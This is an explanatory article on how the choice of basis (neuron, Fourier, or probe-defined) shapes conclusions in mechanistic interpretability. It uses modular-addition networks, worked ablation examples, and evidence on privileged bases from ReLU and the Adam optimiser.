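# Choosing a basis in mechanistic interpretability: neuron, Fourier and probe-defined bases in modular arithmetic

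## Modular addition, the network and its activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, what a trained neural network computes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Analysts study the network's weights, which are fixed by training, and its activations, the intermediate values it produces for a particular input. Activations are long lists of numbers, and an analyst has to choose a basis, the set of axes along which to read them. A pattern that is simple in one basis can look like noise in another. The choice of basis is easiest to study in small networks that add numbers modulo p, because researchers know in advance what such a network should compute and understand unusually well how it does so.

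### Addition on a clock

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Modular addition is this operation for any modulus p. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer, (a + b) mod p, is the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Most experiments use a prime modulus, often 113. With this modulus, *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) gives the example of 70 + 50 = 120, which becomes 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs when p = 113, one for each ordered pair (a, b).

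The network receives each of the two numbers as a one-hot vector. The number 5, for instance, is a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the sixth place and 0 everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the input does not encode that 5 is next to 6 or that 112 wraps round to 0. The output is a choice among 113 labels, which also carry no information about order. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare the task to a Sudoku. The 12,769 answers form a square table, the training data fill some of its cells, and the network has to fill in the rest.

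### The transformer, part by part

The main example here is a one-layer transformer with p = 113, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its input is a sequence of three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The *embedding* is a learned matrix that turns each token's one-hot vector into a list of 128 numbers. Multiplying it by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the embedding works as a lookup table. The network then adds a second learned list that depends on the token's position. The sum begins the *residual stream*, which Elhage and colleagues define as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in.

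*Attention* moves information between tokens. Each of the four attention heads takes a weighted average of linear functions of the tokens' streams and adds the result to the stream of the receiving token. The answer comes out at the equals sign, so that is the receiving token that matters. Nanda and colleagues found that each head there puts, on average, only 0.1% to 0.4% of its weight on the equals sign and nearly all the rest on a and b.

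After attention comes a layer of 512 *neurons*, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. A neuron forms a weighted sum of the 128 stream values, adds a constant, and applies *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation. Two more linear maps, an output matrix and the *unembedding*, turn the activations into 113 *logits*, one score for each candidate answer. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the largest logit marks the network's answer. With x for the stream at the equals sign after attention, and h for the 512 activations:

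h = ReLU(W_in x + b_in)

logits = W_U (W_out h + x)

The lone x in the second line is the part of the stream that bypasses the neurons.

The *loss* on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gave equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. The trained network's loss is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss, and *weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, which discourages solutions that need large weights. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs, or full passes over the training data, and kept the other pairs for testing.

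Other groups leave out attention. The network in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) computes its logits as W σ(U e_a + V e_b), where e_a and e_b are the one-hot inputs, U, V and W are learned matrices and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* by Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) uses 24 neurons for p = 67, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) uses 512 neurons for p = 23. All of these networks have a layer of neurons between the one-hot inputs and the logits, which an analysis of activations requires.

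### Grokking

Researchers first became interested in these networks because of how they learn. In Power and colleagues' main example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all the equations. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalisation until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy approached perfection only near a million. They named this late rise *grokking*. The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a related task, the composition of permutations of five objects, when the network was trained on about 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point of training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together.

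Nanda and colleagues' network grokked after about 10,000 epochs. Balcells plotted a saved run of the same design, in which the training loss fell below 10⁻⁶ after just over 1,000 epochs, but the test loss didn't do so until around 14,000. Between these points, such a network has mostly memorised the training data. At the end of this stage, the network trained by He and colleagues answered (b, a) correctly whenever (a, b) was in the training set, but failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders.

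Weight decay plays a large part in grokking, though its exact role depends on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed, compared with most other interventions they tried, and Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Yet the million-step run described above used no weight decay. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression.

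Grokking is only part of why modular addition became a standard test. The task also suits someone who wants to take a network apart, because an analyst can run every possible input and check an explanation on all 12,769 cases instead of a sample. The analyst also knows exactly what function a correct network must compute. Training takes little compute, and Pearce and colleagues compare these models to fruit flies because they are small enough to map in full and easy to produce by the thousand. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues still called the task a canonical setting for grokking. One drawback is that an analyst who knows the target function also has a good idea of which patterns to look for, and would not have that help with a large language model.

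### The activation table

There are only 12,769 possible input pairs, so we can run the network on all of them and record the 512 neuron activations at the equals sign each time. The result is the *activation table*, a matrix A with one row per pair, one column per neuron and about 6.5 million entries. Each row is the state of the whole layer for one input, and each column is one neuron's activation as a function of a and b. Balcells rearranges a column into a 113 × 113 square, with a along one side and b along the other, so that the neuron's activations can be viewed as an image. He describes this step as the conceptual leap he found most interesting in the exercise, and also hard to grasp.

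The table omits the bypass term x. To test whether this matters, Nanda and colleagues replaced the bypass with zero, and separately with its average. Accuracy did not change, and the loss stayed very low, rising from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zero and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with the average. The logits are therefore close to W_L h, where W_L = W_U W_out, and nearly everything the output depends on passes through the neurons.

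This kind of test, which removes part of the network and measures the change in performance, is called an *ablation*. When the same researchers zeroed the attention heads, the loss rose to 24.3, far worse than guessing. The part can be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a component of a mathematical expansion, so what an ablation removes depends on how the analyst has divided up the network. The replacement value also matters. The part may never be zero in normal operation, which is one reason to try its average value as well.

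### Bases

A *basis* of a space is a set of vectors such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates. For example, the vector (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1 along the ordinary axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same vector has coordinates of about 2.83 and 1.41 along the axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A *linear change of basis* is the matrix multiplication that turns one set of coordinates into the other. The matrix has an inverse, so the change loses no information. In this example both sets of axes are also orthonormal, meaning that the axes have length 1 and are at right angles, so the sum of the squared coordinates stays the same: 9 + 1 = 8 + 2.

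The basis of an activation table A can be changed on either side. Each row is a point in a 512-dimensional space whose given coordinates are the individual neurons. To change basis on the activation side, an analyst chooses other directions in this space, puts them in the columns of an orthonormal matrix R, and computes AR. Each column of A is a function on the 12,769 input pairs (a, b). To change basis on the input side, an analyst chooses a set of functions on these pairs, puts them in the columns of an orthonormal matrix F, and computes the coefficients FᵀA. Doing both gives FᵀAR. The two changes are easy to confuse because people use "basis" both for a set of directions among neurons and for a set of functions of a and b.

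Researchers also use the word "basis" loosely for a few directions that do not span the space, which loses information. They also use it for a collection with more directions than the space has dimensions, which allows many different sets of coordinates for the same point.

### The discrete Fourier transform

The most important input-side basis for modular addition consists of sines and cosines. Let f be any function on the numbers 0 to p − 1, with p odd. The discrete Fourier transform writes it as

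f(a) = c₀ + Σₖ [αₖ cos(2πka/p) + βₖ sin(2πka/p)], for k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2,

with coefficients

c₀ = (1/p) Σₐ f(a)

αₖ = (2/p) Σₐ f(a) cos(2πka/p)

βₖ = (2/p) Σₐ f(a) sin(2πka/p).

For p = 113, this gives one constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. The formula recovers all 113 values of f exactly from the 113 coefficients. He et al. set the constant function to 1/√p and multiply each wave by √(2/p), which makes the basis orthonormal.

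The whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of full cycles the wave makes while a goes once through all p numbers and returns to 0. At k = 14, one cycle takes 113/14, or about 8.07, steps, so the wave almost repeats every 8 numbers. Nanda and colleagues point out that the cosine is 1 at a = 0 and still 0.998 at a = 8. The wave can also be pictured on a clock face, with the number a placed at the angle 2πka/p. Adding 1 to a then moves it k of the 113 divisions around the dial, and the cosine and sine are its horizontal and vertical positions. Frequencies above 56 add nothing new, because k and p − k give the same cosine and the same sine with its sign reversed.

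A cosine and a sine of the same frequency, weighted by αₖ and βₖ, add up to a single wave with height √(αₖ² + βₖ²) and some horizontal shift, or phase. Changing the phase changes αₖ and βₖ but not the height or frequency, so analysts usually count frequencies rather than individual coefficients.

A neuron's column in the activation table depends on two numbers, a and b, so its expansion uses products of one basis function of a and one of b, such as cos(2πka/p) · sin(2πmb/p). There are 113 × 113 of these products, as many as there are input pairs. To ablate a frequency, one computes the expansion, sets the coefficients at that frequency to zero, and adds up the remaining terms.

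### How good is a description?

Analysts often want to replace a complicated quantity y with a simpler approximation ŷ, for instance a column of the table with a few of its waves. The *fraction of variance explained* measures the fit. If ȳ is the average of y over all inputs, it is

1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A perfect approximation scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. In an orthonormal Fourier basis, each component accounts for a separate share of the variance, and the shares add up to 1.

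The measure gives only the size of the unexplained remainder, and a small remainder could still affect the output. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested an approximation of the attention heads by running the network with it in place. If we ignore attention to the equals sign, each head divides its attention between a and b using a sigmoid function. A straight line explained 97.5% of that function's variance over the values that occur. When they replaced the sigmoid with the line, the test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷, which is decent evidence that the network does not use the sigmoid's curvature.

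These tools leave analysts to choose a basis, meaning the axes along which to read the activation table, and to judge whether the choice was right. They can keep the neurons, expand their activity in sine and cosine waves, fit directions to a label such as the correct answer, or use an optimisation procedure to find directions without labels. Exact reconstruction cannot decide between complete bases, because every complete basis reconstructs the activations exactly. Describing the network well in a basis chosen in advance does not settle the choice either. Nanda and colleagues found that waves at a few frequencies describe their network very well, and later theory has started from that finding. Wang and colleagues object that He and colleagues presuppose that sines and cosines suit the task when they explain training by expanding the weights in those functions.

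## How a change of basis changes conclusions

Many of an analyst's conclusions about a network depend on the basis used to read its activations, although the network's logits do not. A change of basis can alter how many units appear active, what happens when the analyst removes one, and which function of the inputs a unit seems to represent.

### The two sides of the activation table

Multiplying the activation table A by Fᵀ expresses each neuron's activations as a sum of waves over the inputs. Each column of FᵀA still belongs to the same neuron, but its entries are the coefficients of those waves instead of activations.

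Multiplying the activation matrix A by any invertible 512 × 512 matrix R, orthonormal or not, changes the basis. Each row of AR still belongs to the same input pair, but each entry is now a weighted sum of all 512 activations for that pair. The row describes the same activation vector in new coordinates, which no longer correspond to individual neurons.

The two changes of basis also lead to different ablations. To remove a direction from neuron space, the analyst applies the same projection to every row, and can do so while the network runs on a single input. Removing a wave from a neuron requires the neuron's activation on every input pair, because each Fourier coefficient is a sum over the whole column. This is easy with 12,769 inputs but infeasible for a language model, which has too many possible inputs to list.

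Nanda and colleagues changed the basis for both the inputs and the activations. For the inputs, they wrote the logits as a sum of waves over all input pairs and deleted every component outside five frequencies, which lowered the loss by 70%. For the activations, they found ten directions in the 512-dimensional neuron space, two for each frequency, through which the neurons affect the logits. Keeping only the part of the activations along these directions halved the loss to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, while removing that part raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

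### What survives

Let Y be the table of logits, with one row per input pair and one column per candidate answer. Apart from the small bypass term, Y = A W_Lᵀ. Since R times its inverse is the identity matrix, we can insert the pair in the middle:

Y = A W_Lᵀ = (AR)(R⁻¹W_Lᵀ)

If the analyst multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix R and the readout weights by the inverse of R, every logit stays the same. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) explains that in a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, the second layer can undo any rotation of the first. A single neuron "could represent any arbitrary feature", meaning any property of the input that the activations encode, without changing the network's outputs. In the transformer, this argument covers only the linear maps after the ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each neuron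 separately, so applying R before it generally gives a different result from applying R after it.

Multiplying the table A by any invertible R preserves its rank, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. It also preserves the span of the columns, the set of all functions of a and b that one can build as weighted sums of neurons. A linear readout can therefore compute exactly the same functions from AR as from A. An orthogonal R (a rotation, a reflection or both) also preserves lengths and angles, but a general R stretches some directions more than others.

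| Property | Any invertible R | Orthogonal R |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, with readout weights multiplied by R⁻¹ | survives | survives |
| Rank | survives | survives |
| Span of the columns | survives | survives |
| Functions a linear readout can compute | survives | survives |
| Lengths of activation vectors and angles between them | can change | survives |
| Number of non-zero coordinates | can change | can change |
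| Effect of zeroing one coordinate | can change | can change |
| What a given coordinate "represents" | can change | can change |

The fourth row describes what a readout can compute in principle. A readout fitted to data with a penalty on large weights may change after a stretch, because a direction with larger activations needs smaller weights and so incurs a smaller penalty.

The last three rows pose a problem for mechanistic interpretability because an analyst relies on them most when dividing a network into parts, and even a pure rotation can change them.

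### A worked example with p = 5

Suppose a layer receives one number a from 0 to 4, and let f = cos(2πa/5) and g = sin(2πa/5). The layer has two neurons with no ReLU, h₁ = f + g and h₂ = f − g, and its output is y = (h₁ + h₂)/2. The g terms cancel, so y = f.

| a | f | g | h₁ | h₂ | y | y with h₁ zeroed | y with the g direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
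| 1 | 0.309 | 0.951 | 1.260 | −0.642 | 0.309 | −0.321 | 0.309 |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.588 | −0.221 | −1.397 | −0.809 | −0.698 | −0.809 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −0.588 | −1.397 | −0.221 | −0.809 | −0.111 | −0.809 |
| 4 | 0.309 | −0.951 | −0.642 | 1.260 | 0.309 | 0.630 | 0.309 |

Suppose an analyst ablates each neuron in turn. At a = 1 the activation vector is (1.260, −0.642) and the output is 0.309. Zeroing h₁ leaves −0.642/2 = −0.321, which has the wrong sign, and zeroing h₂ leaves 0.630, about twice the right value. Over all five inputs, the output after either ablation explains only 50% of the variance of the original output. Mean ablation gives the same results, because both neurons average zero. The analyst concludes that both neurons matter equally and that each mixes two features.

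Another analyst writes the same vector as h = f·(1, 1) + g·(1, −1) and ablates directions. At a = 1, removing the g direction leaves (0.309, 0.309), and the output is still 0.309. Removing the f direction leaves (0.951, −0.951) at a = 1 and makes the output 0 for every input. This analyst concludes that f affects the output and g does not.

In matrix form, the change from neurons to f and g uses

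R = ½ × [1, 1; 1, −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The readout weights on h₁ and h₂ were ½ and ½. After multiplication by R⁻¹ they are 1 on f and 0 on g, so the idle feature is visible in the weights before anyone runs an ablation. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) applies the same idea to a recurrent network, one that updates a hidden state at each step of a sequence. Its "readout basis" splits the hidden space into the part that the output weights use and the part they ignore. That network's updates are linear apart from added constants, so it can run in the new basis. Other recurrent networks can't, because the action of their nonlinearity depends on the basis.

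Changing the basis on the input side also changes the number of non-zero entries. In token order, h₁ has five non-zero values. In the Fourier basis, it has two non-zero coefficients, 1 for the cosine and 1 for the sine at frequency 1. The coefficients for the constant and both waves at frequency 2 are zero. The full table A has ten non-zero entries, FᵀA has four, and FᵀAR has two, one for each feature.

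Whether h₁ "mixes two features" also depends on what the analyst counts as a feature. Because h₁ equals the single shifted wave √2 cos(2πa/5 − π/4), an analyst who counts each frequency as one feature would say that h₁ contains only one.

This particular R keeps all angles and shrinks all lengths by the same factor, √2. If only one feature is rescaled, so that the coordinates are f and 10g, a readout can still recover f exactly, but activation vectors that were far apart in angle now nearly line up. Such a stretch affects some measures of similarity between two networks' representations but not others. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) explains, plain canonical correlation analysis (CCA) doesn't change under any invertible linear map, whereas linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) stays the same only under orthogonal changes and uniform rescaling. Comparing the table (f, g) with (f, 10g)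 gives the maximum similarity of 1 under CCA and about 0.71 under linear CKA.

A similarity measure that ignores more changes of basis is not always better. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) found that centered kernel alignment (CKA) revealed consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random initializations, while canonical correlation analysis (CCA) did not. This is apparently because CCA discards lengths, which were informative.

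### Removing or replacing a direction can also mislead

The direction-based analysis gave the tidier answer in the p = 5 layer, but it also depends on the analyst's choices, because ablating a direction is not well defined until the analyst specifies what stays fixed. In the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), removing (1, 1) at a = 1 gave an output of 0. If the analyst instead pairs (1, 1) with (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to it, the same activation vector is −0.642·(1, 1) + 1.902·(1, 0). Setting the first coefficient to zero then leaves (1.902, 0), for an output of 0.951. Perpendicular axes avoid this problem because each coordinate depends only on its own axis.

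In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a linear network with three hidden neurons. It maps a number x to the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only h₃ appears to carry x to the output.

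Makelov and colleagues then use *activation patching*, which runs the network on one input but replaces part of its activation with that from another input. When x = 1 and the patch comes from a run with x = 3, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 3, as expected. But patching only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output is again 3. The patch has converted variation in h₁, which does not affect the output, into activity in h₂, which is normally zero. An analyst who saw only the output would think that this direction carried x.

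Whether this is an illusion depends on the basis. Makelov and colleagues rotate the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of its axes. This axis has the value x/√2 and contributes to the output with weight √2, so it carries the signal. Of the other two axes, one varies without affecting the output and the other is always 0. The original h₃ direction is a combination of those two, so patching h₃ now looks like the illusion. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either account.

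They regard this ambiguity as an artefact of the toy network. In the transformers they study, the equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the architecture to limit the choice of basis, because behaviour alone would not.

### A detector that is simple in one basis

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights and labels coordinates of the residual stream with the program's variables, so an analyst can change the basis while knowing exactly what the network computes. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) compiled two programs that compute whether the previous symbol is A and the current one is B. One stores the result as a number and the other as true or false. A third program, the control, computes a property of the current symbol alone. The test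 covered all 243 possible sequences, which gave 1,215 examples after excluding the position with no predecessor.

Erramilli fitted an additive model, a weighted sum of coordinates with no products between them, in two bases. The native basis contains all the compiler's variables. One of these is the finished detector, which already holds the answer, so the additive model's fit was perfect. In the restricted basis, which contains only variables available before the detector forms, such as the current and previous symbols, the additive model explained only about half of the detector's variance. Adding products of pairs of coordinates restored a perfect fit, and the model selected the correct product, "previous symbol is A" times "current symbol is B". The control program needed no products in either basis.

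To derive the one half, let u be 1 if the previous symbol is A and v be 1 if the current symbol is B, and let each be 0 otherwise. If all nine pairs of symbols are equally common, the best additive approximation to uv is u/3 + v/3 − 1/9. It gives 5/9 when both conditions hold, 2/9 when one holds and −1/9 when neither does. Over the nine pairs, its squared errors add up to 4/9 and the squared deviations of uv from its mean add up to 8/9, so it explains exactly half of the variance.

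To check whether the output uses the detector, Erramilli zeroed the detector's coordinates just before the readout. The fraction of the output's variance explained fell from 1.00 to about −0.05 in the numeric program and to −0.51 in the true/false program. Restoring the coordinates from the additive model raised it only to about 0.55 in both programs, while restoring them from the model with products raised it to 1.00. The −0.51 is partly an artefact, because the true/false program has separate coordinates for "true" and "false", and zeroing both creates a state that never occurs in normal operation.

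Reconstruction scores can also make the wrong model look good. The additive model explained 93% of the variance in the true/false program's detector coordinates, mostly by predicting the common negative case correctly, but it missed the rare positives that the output depends on.

The restricted basis leaves the detector out, and no invertible change of basis could do that. The experiment therefore says more about which coordinates an analyst includes than about rotation. The same issue arises in modular addition, where the wave cos(2πk(a + b)/p) is a single function of the sum but needs products when written in terms of a and b separately:

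cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

An additive model, meaning any function of a plus any function of b, explains none of this wave's variance, because the wave averages to zero over b for every fixed a. But if a layer already has a direction that carries the wave, a linear readout needs only that direction. Whether the network "computes an interaction" therefore depends on whether the analyst starts from the inputs or from that direction.

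### Is a basis only notation?

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) explains basis independence using the example of an object's mass, which stays the same whichever direction we call north. One could object that a network's computation is likewise whatever stays the same when the basis changes, and that the rest is notation.

The objection is partly right. Zeroing h₁ in the p = 5 layer is an operation on the network that can be described in any coordinates. In terms of f and g, it moves the activation at a = 1 from (0.309, 0.951) to (−0.321, 0.321), and the output is −0.321 in both descriptions. The result of a fully specified ablation therefore does not depend on the basis. However, the basis does determine which ablations the analyst thinks to run and how many parts the layer seems to have, so a claim such as "the layer uses two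 features" depends on it. Erramilli calls the choice of coordinates "an experimental hypothesis", which seems the right way to treat it.

Sparsity can count as evidence even though it depends on the basis. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) pointed out that a Fourier transform is a rotation and that a randomly initialised matrix does not look sparse in the Fourier basis. If a trained matrix does, training has aligned the weights with those waves. This inference is much weaker if the analyst searched for the basis after training, because any single column is perfectly sparse in a basis that has that column as an axis. The evidence is stronger if many neurons are sparse in the same basis. In a network trained on modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that 496 of 512 neurons each have over 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency in one input-side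 basis, and that none do in another. The score before training also matters. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) found that untrained networks already scored higher in one basis than in another.

Rotating the basis also changes feature counts in real networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that matched individual units in a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. The number fell as the layer's basis was randomly rotated further. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, a random rotation would have changed which concepts were found but not how many. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on layers with no activation function and found no such drop, though those layers also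 had far fewer units that matched a concept.

The idea that a rotation is harmless also assumes that the rest of the network can undo it. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) give the example of shuffling an image's pixels, an orthogonal change that leaves CKA the same but destroys the image's spatial structure. Brown and colleagues similarly applied random rotations just before the nonlinearity in an image classifier with 92% accuracy, then froze the rotated layers and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not recover the lost accuracy, which stayed about as low as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

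Another response is to derive the axes from the network itself. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes an "interaction basis" that stays the same under invertible linear changes to the activations and is meant to separate the interactions between neighbouring layers as far as possible. The paper proves that it achieves this separation when the map from one layer to the next is linear, but only conjectures that the resulting description of a real network would be easier to interpret.

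## The neuron basis and when its axes matter

Neurons are the easiest axes to take from the network, because activations are already recorded in these coordinates. Whether these axes matter beyond convenience depends on whether the neuron basis is *privileged*, meaning that the architecture or training procedure treats its axes differently from other directions.

The usual argument for the neuron basis is that an MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Rotating the input to this nonlinearity changes the result in a way that no later linear map can undo, so the neuron axes are special inside an MLP. The residual stream has no such operation. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps, which can absorb any rotation, so its axes should be arbitrary. Experiments support the claim about MLPs. The claim about the residual stream holds for the architecture but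 fails for transformers trained in the usual way.

### Why ReLU singles out the neurons

If two neurons receive the input x = (0, −1), ReLU outputs (0, 0). If we first apply a 45-degree rotation R, the input becomes (0.71, −0.71), and ReLU outputs (0.71, 0). A later layer could compensate for the rotation only if some matrix B satisfied ReLU(Rx) = B ReLU(x) for every x. No such B exists, because for this input ReLU(x) is zero, which makes B ReLU(x) zero for any B, while ReLU(Rx) is nonzero.

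Some changes have the same effect whether they are made before or after ReLU, such as swapping two neurons or doubling a neuron's value. Multiplying by −1 does not, because ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives a short proof that permutations combined with positive rescalings are the only invertible linear maps that pass through ReLU. Suppose that ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for all x, with A and B invertible. Setting x to minus the k-th axis vector makes the right-hand side zero, so the k-th column of A has no negative entries. Setting x to the axis vector itself then shows that A and B have the same columns. Now suppose that one row of A has two positive entries, u in column k and v in column m, and let x have v in place k, −u in place m and zeros elsewhere. In that row, Ax equals uv − uv = 0, so the left-hand side is 0. On the right-hand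 side, ReLU replaces −u with 0, which leaves uv. Since uv is positive, this is a contradiction. No row of A can be all zeros because A is invertible, so each row has exactly one non-zero entry.

The permitted maps depend on the activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* derives them for several functions. A sigmoid allows only permutations, while a layer with no nonlinearity allows every invertible matrix. *Relative Representations* (2024) extends the permutation-and-rescaling description to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. For ReLU, the permitted maps alone are enough to identify the neuron axes, because the only finite sets of half-lines from the origin that all these maps preserve lie along those axes.

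*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* also tests the theory on an image classifier. The input to one ReLU layer was transformed, the network up to that point was frozen, and the later layers were retrained for 50 epochs. A random permutation with positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. This is a useful control for the experiment of Brown and colleagues, in which retraining could not repair a rotation, because it shows that retraining can compensate for a transformation of the permitted kind.

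They also joined the early layers of one trained classifier to the later layers of another, trained from different random weights. A connecting layer that could only permute and rescale channels reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the ReLU layers. An unrestricted linear layer with added constants barely reduced it. The neurons in the two networks therefore correspond fairly well but not completely, and some of what the networks share must lie in combinations of neurons.

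### The residual stream and Adam

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers were up to 20 times larger than any other. This is not what we would expect if the stream's axes were arbitrary. A feature should then point in a more or less random direction and, in a stream with d coordinates, contribute about 1/√d of its size to each.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier and found outliers in 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The coordinates of a random direction in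 a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with only one non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

A kurtosis above 3 is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the features' values could happen to be Gaussian.

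Elhage and colleagues then examined the possible causes. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it, depends slightly on the axes because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each its own scale. They replaced it with a version that does neither. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding error was another possible cause of the outliers. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might be useful to keep large features in their own coordinates. Yet rotating the finished model's weights changed its loss only slightly, much less than changing the random starting point did. Rounding could still have mattered during training, so two more models were trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other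 used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original and had a stream kurtosis of about 3. However, the heavy tails reappeared in the layers' own coordinates in the model with one shared rotation, while they almost vanished there in the model with separate rotations. The outliers therefore seem to come from computation inside the layers, and mostly arise when all the layers work in the same basis.

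This left the optimiser, Adam. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square, and changes the weight by −η m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. On the first step, if we ignore ε, every weight moves by η whatever the size of its gradient.

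If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), gradient descent moves along this direction whichever axes we use, but the direction of Adam's first step depends on the axes. In the original axes, Adam's first step is along (1, 1), because it moves equally along both axes and both coordinates of the gradient are positive. Both coordinates are also positive along the axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so Adam again moves equally along both, but in the original coordinates this step is along (1, 0).

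Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, which does not commute with rotation. Adam commutes only with reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, so it singles out axes much as ReLU does. Singh tested this on attention heads, whose scores depend only on the product of the query and key weight matrices. Applying the same rotation to both matrices therefore leaves the model unchanged. Two copies that differed only by such a rotation remained equivalent under gradient descent, but Adam separated them on the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56% in relative size. The experiment confirms that Adam depends on the basis, but it does not concern the outliers in the residual stream.

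Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam by elimination and allowed that some other mechanism might be responsible. A more direct comparison trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on short children's stories with two optimisers. With Adam, the model reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of over 100. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes, the excess stayed near 0 throughout training. This is strong evidence that Adam is responsible in a model of that size. But SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the treatment of the axes was not the only difference between the two runs.

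*From Attention to Activation* (2024) removes much of that difficulty by keeping Adam but rotating the gradients before Adam computes its averages. This optimiser, OrthoAdam, greatly reduced the kurtosis and effectively eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reduced outliers in a 130-million-parameter transformer by raising ε, which makes Adam's step sizes depend less on the individual weight. It also found that SGD produced fewer outlier features than Adam, though still some, in an image classifier that learned about equally fast with either optimiser. Together, these results are convincing evidence that Adam's separate step sizes are a major cause.

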